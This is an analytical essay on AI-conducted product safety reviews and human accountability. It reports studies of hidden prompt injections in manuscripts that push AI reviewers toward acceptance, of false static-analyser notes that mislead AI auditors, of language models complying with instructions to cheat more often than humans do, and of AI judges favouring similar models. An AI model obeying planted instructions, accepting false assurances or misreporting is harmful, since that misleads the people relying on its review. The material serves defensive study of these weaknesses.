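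When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, and in the die-roll task they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. When told to cheat fully, human helpers complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, while four language models, now old, complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. A colleague who fills in the form might refuse to leave out the adult accounts, so a team that uses an AI instead may lose that check. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people lie more readily to an AI reviewer than to a human one.

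Their results do suggest that a questionnaire should ask specific questions. A team asked "Can an adult's account appear among the suggestions?" has to tell the truth or lie outright, whereas "Describe any risks to minors" leaves plenty of room for a convenient answer. If an AI assistant fills in the form, the company can explicitly ban false answers in each request, which was the most effective safeguard in the experiments. The company should also keep every draft and send repeated resubmissions to a person. To measure the effect of wording, it can submit several honest descriptions of the same feature and compare the ratings.

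### Hidden instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the document it is reviewing as text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Some researchers have tried to exploit this in peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, July 2025) identified 18 manuscripts on a public preprint server that contained concealed messages to AI reviewers. Most of the messages demanded a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three supplied an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

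Some people defended the hidden messages as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could use a harmless instruction, whereas these messages consistently favoured the authors. Nobody knows whether the messages changed any decisions. More papers may have contained them than were found, since authors could hide a message in the version they submitted to a journal and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

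Hidden messages have been very effective against some models in experiments. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) gave three small, older models four versions of one medical paper, three of which had deliberate flaws. Adding a hidden message raised the share of recommendations to accept from 0% to nearly 100%. It also reduced the share of reviews that identified every planted flaw, from 18.9% to 8.5%, so a person who checked only the AI's written review would have seen fewer of the problems.

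Warning an AI reviewer to ignore hidden instructions helps a little. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four models review 180 medical manuscripts. They then hid an instruction in each manuscript that contradicted the model's first recommendation, and tested the models with and without a warning to disregard any such instruction. Overall, the recommendation changed in 84.4% of cases without the warning and 76.8% with it, but they concluded that warnings don't meaningfully help.

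But most of these instructions told the model to reject a paper, because the models had accepted nearly all of them at first. In a risk review, the worry is an instruction to approve. Separating the two directions gives a different picture:

| Hidden instruction | Recommendation changed, no warning | Recommendation changed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| To reject (643 cases) | 86% | 81% |
| To approve (77 cases) | 75% | 40% |

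The second row is based on few cases, and the results vary a lot between models. With the warning, Claude Opus 4 switched to approval in 3 of 32 cases and ChatGPT in 17 of 27. Some of the changes may have been chance, as nobody tested how often a model's verdict changed when it reviewed an unaltered manuscript again. Even so, 40% is far too high for a safety check.

Resistance to hidden instructions differs greatly between models. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, put an instruction that only software could read into 898 conference papers and tested 12 models. With the instruction added, Gemini-3-Flash raised its score to at least 8 out of 10 for 63% to 69% of the papers it had originally scored below 8, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 did so for less than 5% of such papers. Current models may resist this trick well, but attackers can improve their methods.

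An employee who hid an instruction in a design document would risk their job for a faster launch, but outsiders may have more to gain. A company's AI reviewer may read a supplier's documentation, and the AI tools at the FDA and the NRC work with documents from companies that want approval. No such attempt appears to be public. Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. A mismatch would be a good reason to send the file to a person, but the comparison can't catch a visible instruction deep in a long document.

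### Reassuring results from other tools

An AI reviewer often receives output from other software along with the product's description. This may include the results of static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao tested what happens when such results are wrong. They gave AI auditors from four companies pairs of functions, one with a known security flaw and one with that flaw fixed, and added notes in the style of a static analyser.

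Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. The auditors could have disproved either kind by reading the function. For comparison, the researchers also tested true notes about the same operations.

Deepseek-chat identified 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a later round, the drop was between 13 and 19 percentage points for four of seven models. False alarms did no comparable harm. With them, deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, because an alarm led it to look for the check and find it. It often accepted an assurance without looking.

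The notes hardly changed the results for two of the first four models, probably in part because those models called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. The test also used isolated pieces of code, where the evidence against a false note was only a few lines away.

An AI reviewer of the contacts tool could make the same mistake with a test report marked "age filter passed". The test may have used only accounts with truthful birth dates, while the man with three friends in the class registered as a 15-year-old. A false "passed" is more dangerous than a reported failure because someone would probably investigate the failure, while the "passed" gives neither the AI nor a busy person a reason to look further.

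Telling the AI to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction improved accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new data. It worked better to have the AI check each note against the code in a separate step, then show the auditor which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for deepseek-chat, but a second model's gain was only half as large and could have been chance. In a risk review, the reviewer often can't disprove an assurance from the document alone, so the separate check may have to be a new test with falsified ages.

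### A second AI with the same blind spots

A company may add a second AI to catch the first one's mistakes, but this helps less the more often both miss the same hazards. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 hazards. If their misses are independent, the second AI misses about 20% of the 20 that the first missed, so about four get past both. If they miss the same 20, all 20 get through.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If m is the share of hazards each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

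m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation (r) | Hazards both miss, out of 100 | Hazards the second reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a company that assumes they are independent might state in its safety case that the pair misses 4% of hazards when it actually misses 12%.

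Large studies show that language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. The 60% can't go straight into the table because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

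Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this overlap does to AI judges. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is the 16 points of agreement above chance divided by the 32 points possible, or 0.5. In this simple version, similarity equals r in the table above. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

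All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). This is a problem for AI developers who use one of their models to judge another. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies are from 2025, and neither tested models on finding product hazards.

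Self-review is also weak when the reviewer has no outside reference. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewing code from its own model family, with no separate statement of what the code should do, can only compare the code with itself, not with its purpose. An AI that checks an AI-written risk assessment needs an outside reference too, such as a fixed list of requirements for products used by children.

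Adding a review by a different model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had apparently written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model.

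If a company combines AI reviews by majority vote, it can discard a hazard that only one reviewer noticed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The company should keep every plausible hazard for a person to examine, although each extra reviewer then adds false alarms.

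### The approval threshold

An AI reviewer may estimate risk well and still let dangerous products through, because management decides how much risk warrants action. The clearest public example is Meta's advertising business, which uses automated risk scores at a huge scale, though not to review product risk. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 (reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95% certainty of fraud. It let likely fraudsters below that threshold keep advertising but charged them more.

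If the scores are accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and none of the 1,000 gets banned. Banning advertisers with a score of exactly 95% stops 95 fraudsters for every five honest businesses it hurts. If banning were Meta's only option, a 95% threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest business were 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. The higher prices gave Meta another option, so it may not have weighed the two mistakes this way.

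According to the documents, the team that vetted advertisers in the first half of 2025 also could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Some high-spending accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down, while a small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta shut it down.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the higher prices were meant to reduce scams by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted his claim that Meta's teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud. His quoted replies in the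 November article don't address the 95% threshold.

A company typically sets a risk limit below which the AI can approve a feature by itself. Suppose the AI correctly estimates that each of 2,000 features has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If the limit is 0.5%, people review all 2,000. If a manager with a long backlog raises the limit to 2%, the AI approves them all, including about 20 that would cause serious harm. The AI's estimates are as accurate as before, so a report on its accuracy would not reveal the change.

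A company can make such changes visible by recording who moved the limit and why, and by estimating how many more dangerous features will launch as a result. It should also agree on the limit before a backlog builds up. Executives could still choose a high limit, but they couldn't present the choice as a technical detail.

### Changes after validation

A company that tests an AI reviewer learns how well it handles current products under current rules. Fraudsters and careless teams then find cases that the rules don't cover. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies, while the others "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a presentation that Reuters saw. An AI that applied those policies perfectly would have passed about 112 of the 146.

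The product can also change after it is approved. An AI reviewer might approve the contacts tool when it suggests only pupils at the same school. Later, a second team adds private video calls, and a third extends the suggestions to neighbouring towns. Each change may look minor to an AI that sees only the latest request, but together they let a stranger in another town call a child. Each new review should therefore cover the whole product as it will be after the change, and the company should withdraw an old approval once the product no longer matches the description it was based on.

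The people who submit cases also adapt to the reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing. It concludes that a fixed test can overestimate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can observe and query the reviewer and adjust their papers. There is good evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, but much less evidence about how they respond after a journal or conference introduces defences. A company's first validation of an AI safety reviewer has the same limitation, because product teams have not yet had a chance to learn what the reviewer approves.

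Li and colleagues warn that a supplier's updates may alter a model's results even when researchers repeat the same test with the same settings. A company can rerun a set of seeded cases after each update, but a small set may miss a serious decline. Suppose an update raises the share of hazards that the AI misses from 5% to 10%. With 100 seeded cases and an alarm set at ten misses, the company has only a 55% chance of noticing. With 400 cases and an alarm set at 29 misses, the chance is about 97%. Either test would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. The company has to keep these cases secret and replace them regularly, or product teams and the AI's developers may learn to pass the test.

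## Who is answerable when an AI-conducted review is wrong?

Suppose the contacts tool launched after an AI review, and the man with three friends in the class used it to reach a 14-year-old. Her parents ask who decided the tool was safe. The company can probably produce a form with a manager's name on it, but the manager may have spent two minutes on the case and had no authority to delay the launch. The AI can't lose its job, pay damages or appear in court, so a person or the company has to answer for the decision.

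In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes responsibility from accountability, which people often use interchangeably. Responsibility is an obligation to do something, while accountability is being prepared to explain to others what one did or failed to do.

### What a signature needs behind it

A sign-off makes someone accountable only if the company names a person who knows the case, can stop the launch, records the reasons for the decision and faces consequences if it was careless. A company can have a signature on every form even when one of these conditions isn't met.

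| Part of accountability | How it can fail while the signature remains |
|---|---|
| A named person | Five people sign, and each relies on the other four |
| Knowledge of the case | The signer has read the AI's summary but not the design documents |
| Power to stop the launch | The signer can comment, but only a senior executive can delay a release |
| A record of reasons | The AI writes the reasons, and nobody checks them |
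| Consequences | The signer has left the company by the time the harm comes to light |

Signers probably lose knowledge of the case first, because acquiring it takes time. Suppose ten people sign for 20,000 assessments a year. Over 220 eight-hour working days, each signs about nine a day, with about 53 minutes for each. If the company keeps only two of them because an AI now writes the assessments, each signs about 45 a day, with less than 11 minutes for each. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes how scarce time and productivity targets turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance.

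Written reasons are also weaker evidence that a person has thought about the case than they were when someone had to write them. An AI reviewer can produce a page of reasons in seconds, whether or not anyone reads it.

A company often faces consequences for a decision when the people who made it do not. In August 2026, Meta settled a child safety case with 47 state attorneys general, the District of Columbia and three US territories. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Meta will pay up to about $17 billion and change some of its products, but that it admitted no wrongdoing and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not have to face cross-examination. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge separately ruled that Meta must pay $25 billion for lies about its privacy practices. Neither case was about AI review.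 Payments this large give a company a strong reason to prevent harm, but a payment alone doesn't establish which review failed or why.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on someone who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) found this pattern in several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

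One of the accidents is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed. The indicator showed only that the control system had sent the order to close. The operators acted as if the valve were closed, and much of the early blame went to them.

A risk reviewer may approve a product after reading "age filter passed" in an AI's assessment. If the filter turns out to admit anyone who lies about their age, the approval will have the reviewer's name on it, but investigators may not find out who chose the AI, wrote its instructions, set its approval threshold and decided how many cases the reviewer had to close each day.

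Even a good safety measure can weaken a person's responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the example of someone who supervises a drone. If the software blocks the most dangerous manoeuvres, a crash becomes less likely, but the supervisor has less control and in extreme cases becomes a scapegoat. A company would face the same trade-off if it let human reviewers raise the risk ratings an AI assigns but never lower them.

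In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues first that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, which fits the results from flight simulators and medicine. Green also argues that the policies may do harm. If a government may use an algorithm only when a person oversees it, appointing an overseer makes the algorithm acceptable, even if that person can't detect its mistakes. The public then worries less about an algorithm that is no safer, and when it fails, officials and suppliers can blame the overseer. Green instead wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can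 oversee it as planned, and then seek public approval.

The argument also applies fairly well to companies. Meta says experts double-check its AI's work, and the FDA says much the same about its own AI tools. The value of these assurances depends entirely on the share of errors the experts catch, and neither organisation seems to have published that figure.

Someone should still sign off on the review. The girl's parents need a person who can reopen the case, explain the decision and switch the tool off. They may be able to get compensation from the company without proving which employee was careless, but a payment doesn't correct the tool or explain what happened. If a company abolished the sign-off to spare its reviewers, it might have nobody who has to answer for a wrong review.

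Elish and Green give better reasons for holding a different person answerable than for holding no one answerable. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that leaders make a company's high-level policy and so can't pass their accountability to an AI. By the same logic, they can't pass it to a junior reviewer. The executive who set the threshold and the workload should answer for those choices, and the reviewer should answer for missing anything a careful person could have found in the time available.

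### Does accountability make people check?

Accountability could also prevent mistakes, if people check an AI more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again by having students fly simulated flights with an imperfect aid.

Some students had to account for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or how well they followed the target with the joystick. Another group did not have to account for anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for response time or the joystick task did not have this benefit.

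If the same is true of risk reviewers, it matters what their managers ask about. A manager who asks every week how many cases a reviewer has closed, and never what the reviewer found, holds the reviewer accountable for speed. The reviewer may then feel a lot of pressure and still not check the AI any better.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with help from an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

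The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable, their performance did not change significantly. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, but careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable.

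A sentence above the signature box reminding reviewers that they are responsible is unlikely to help much. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI, some participants read about the system's errors, others about their own responsibility, and others only general information. Reading about errors led people to check more, but reading about responsibility did not.

Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability usually works best when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain their decision, and don't know what their audience thinks. Risk reviewers usually know that the product team wants to launch. If they have to explain themselves only to that team, they could put more care into justifying approvals than into finding hazards.

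### The Federal Trade Commission's order on Facebook

The law could force companies to add the missing parts of accountability. Among the rules discussed here, those that apply most directly to product reviews come from a privacy case that Facebook, now Meta, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for $5 billion. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether the company informs users properly and gets their consent where necessary. The company must document its decision on everything it launches.

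The order also requires a longer written report for any product with a material risk, such as one directed to minors. The contacts tool would therefore need one if Meta built it. The report must describe any other safeguards the company knew about but did not use, with a reason for each. If the team considered leaving out all adult accounts and decided against it, the report would have to explain why.

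The order also requires compliance officers to send a quarterly report on the reviews to the chief executive and to an independent outside assessor. The company can't remove the officers or the assessor without a majority vote of a committee of independent directors. The assessor evaluates the privacy programme every two years for 20 years and can't base findings primarily on management's assertions.

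Facebook's executives, including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, have to certify compliance to the FTC every quarter and every year, according to the company's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020). When the FTC announced the settlement in 2019, it warned that a false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties for the individuals who signed it. But Zuckerberg can't know tens of thousands of cases a year, so the accuracy of his certification depends on the review process.

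An AI-conducted review could probably satisfy the FTC's order against Meta. The order's rules on product reviews don't require a person to carry out the reviews. Its rules on outside app developers do mention "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", so Meta's lawyers could argue that the FTC asked for manual work where it wanted it. The order also requires the company to adjust its programme when "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" become available.

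An "instant decision" based on a questionnaire would be harder to defend for a product with a material risk. An AI can fill in every heading of the report, but it has no record of which safeguards the team rejected, or why, unless someone provides one. The order also lists the privacy review among the safeguards whose effectiveness the company must test at least once a year. Meta would therefore need evidence that its AI reviews find risks, not just records that they took place. No court or regulator seems to have ruled publicly on whether AI review meets these requirements.

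Even full compliance with the order would leave some hazards unaddressed, because the order protects information. It clearly covers a tool that reveals a child's school to strangers, but it may not cover one that helps a man befriend the child, unless that tool also misuses her data.

It is also unclear who will supervise the order. In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten it, partly because of Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Facebook had promised that children could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved, but its coding errors let them join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts, according to the FTC. Under the proposal, Meta could not have launched new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given an outsider some power to stop a launch, which the 2020 order leaves with the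 company.

Meta accused the FTC of trying to "dramatically rewrite" the settlement. Its lawyer also told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If Meta wins this argument, the FTC would presumably need the court's agreement to add a rule on AI reviewers.

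### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The article is unusual in naming this tendency, automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

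These rules address a signer's knowledge and power, but the experiments with warnings and reminders suggest that awareness does little to counter automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

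*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes oversight under Article 14 of the Act as a control that does not move accountability to the human reviewer. A company could still blame the reviewer in practice.

Most AI reviewers of products would probably fall outside Article 14 anyway. The article covers AI that is itself one of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. It also covers AI used for listed purposes, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list does not include deciding which of a company's own features may launch. An AI that helps a manufacturer assess a machine is not obviously a component of that machine either, though no court has settled this.

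An AI reviewer could therefore assess a high-risk system without itself being high-risk. Article 9 requires the maker of the assessed system to manage its risks throughout its life. It does not require a person to find every hazard, so an AI could do much of this work, but the maker would remain responsible for the result.

Article 14 is untested in practice because it does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

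### The SCHUFA ruling on scores that others follow

A company might claim that its AI only recommends and that a person makes every decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender an unfavourable score for a loan applicant, and the lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

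The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain how the agency had reached the score.

The same reasoning applies to an AI's risk rating. If reviewers overturn one rating in a thousand, the AI makes the decision in practice, whatever is written on the form. But the court did not set a percentage, and even a very low overturn rate could mean that the ratings are nearly always right.

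The ruling would probably not stop a company from using AI to review products. It interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article protects people from certain fully automated decisions about them. Approving the contacts tool is a decision about a product, even though it affects millions of people. Courts have apparently not extended the ruling to product reviews.

Article 35 of the GDPR is more relevant. It requires an impact assessment before a company uses personal data in ways that are likely to put people at high risk. If the company has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice. An AI could draft the assessment, but a company that never consulted its officer would not comply. How closely the officer has to examine an AI's draft is another untested question.

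### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a wider range of harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Instagram. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks of their services every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to children and to people's physical and mental well-being, so the case of a man who befriends pupils through a contacts tool is clearly relevant.

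Article 41 requires a compliance department that is independent of the company's operations. Its officers must make sure the company identifies the risks and reports them properly. Under Article 37, an outside organisation audits the company every year at the company's expense. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

The Act requires companies to assess risks "diligently" but does not require a person to write the assessment, so an AI could do much of the work. A company would struggle to call the process diligent if nobody had tested the AI or read its findings, but regulators and courts have not yet decided how much human scrutiny is enough.

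Somebody also has to decide which new functions are likely to have a critical impact. If an AI makes that decision and wrongly classes the contacts tool as a minor change, the company won't carry out the assessment that Article 34 requires before launch. The yearly assessment might correct the mistake, but children could use the tool for months before then.

The outside auditors could find such mistakes if they examined cases that the AI had rated as minor. They would miss these mistakes if they only confirmed that the company had a procedure and followed it. Similarly, the UK's largest audit firms approved their own tools without measuring how the tools affected audits.

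Companies must also publish reports on their risk assessments and audits, though they can remove confidential information. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, so that outsiders can examine the reasoning. The EU reports partly allow this, but they cover a platform's risks as a whole, so the parents of the 14-year-old would probably not find the review of the contacts tool in them.

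## Which review designs keep people scrutinising?

These laws leave companies to decide how people and AI should share a review. In experiments, people catch more of an AI's mistakes when they have to think about a case before seeing its answer, and they miss fewer rare targets when known examples appear regularly among the real cases. There is much less evidence for other sensible measures, such as giving a reviewer the power to stop a launch.

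### Thinking before the AI answers

In an independent first read, a person records a judgement before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that most needed replacing.

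Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no AI | 64% | 48% |

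Designs that made people think first hardly changed overall accuracy, but they helped on meals where the AI was wrong. On those meals, people who saw the AI's suggestion at once did about a sixth as well as people without AI. People who had to think first did better, but still just over half as well as people without AI.

The three designs that made people think did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than a short wait. But if reviewers record their answers, the company can later compare them with the AI's. Participants who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that lets reviewers pick the tool they like most may get less scrutiny.

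A medical trial found no overall benefit from having doctors answer before they saw the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference in final scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

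The AI alone scored close to 90%, so doctors usually did better by following it. Nobody planted errors to see who would catch them. The trial is good evidence that a first read doesn't raise average quality when the AI is better than the person. It provides little evidence about the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the reason for having a first read.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking the AI second. Doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Even so, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A company that wants the AI to find hazards its reviewer missed should therefore give the AI only the product documents, then use ordinary software to show the reviewer which hazards on the AI's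 list are missing from their own.

A first read also needs enough time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that people who worked alone first did better when they had enough time, while access to the AI from the start helped only under time pressure. A company that allows only ten minutes for a first read may get a worse review than if it had given reviewers the AI from the start.

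Reviewers may also abandon a first answer they weren't sure of. In an analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. A reviewer might hesitate to list a hazard like the man with three friends in the class. The software should keep the original list and require a reason for removing anything from it.

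The form should also accept "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to give that answer once they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong. A reviewer who admits to not knowing how the tool ranks suggestions has identified a question for the engineers, which might go unasked if the AI supplied a plausible answer first.

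Reviewers should also record their own ratings before they see the AI's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities and saw an arbitrary number either before or after the background information. Their estimates were closer to the number when they saw it first.

Giving reviewers smaller questions may also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same sign of over-reliance. A risk reviewer could work out who can appear in the tool's suggestions, and what a stranger learns from them, before rating the whole tool.

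The AI can also ask questions instead of listing hazards. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people produced better creative work when a language model questioned them, whereas its suggestions did not bring the expected improvement. The questions took more mental effort. Imagining how someone could abuse a product is partly creative work, so a question such as "Who might want to find one particular child?" could help reviewers search for hazards better than a finished list would. The experiment did not test this.

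### When explanations help

Many companies have AI reviewers explain their ratings so that people can check them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of explanations on 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would not give the best results.

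People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence did better than people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, for example, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their scores. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

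The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about those, people did about 5% better if they saw an explanation of its answer than if they saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy to see, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and became more careful. An AI reviewer's worst omissions are unlikely to be as easy to notice.

The form of the explanation matters too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning significantly increased people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, while highlighting passages in the text had no significant effect. Written reasoning can be convincing by itself, without sending the reader back to the evidence as highlighting does. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance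 and improved accuracy.

An AI can also argue both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

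A risk reviewer could therefore ask the AI for its strongest arguments for and against the contacts tool, with the passage in the design documents that supports each one. But if the AI lists only eight of nine hazards, its explanations of those eight won't reveal the ninth.

### Why people miss rare targets

Even people who do the searching themselves miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target among other objects. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

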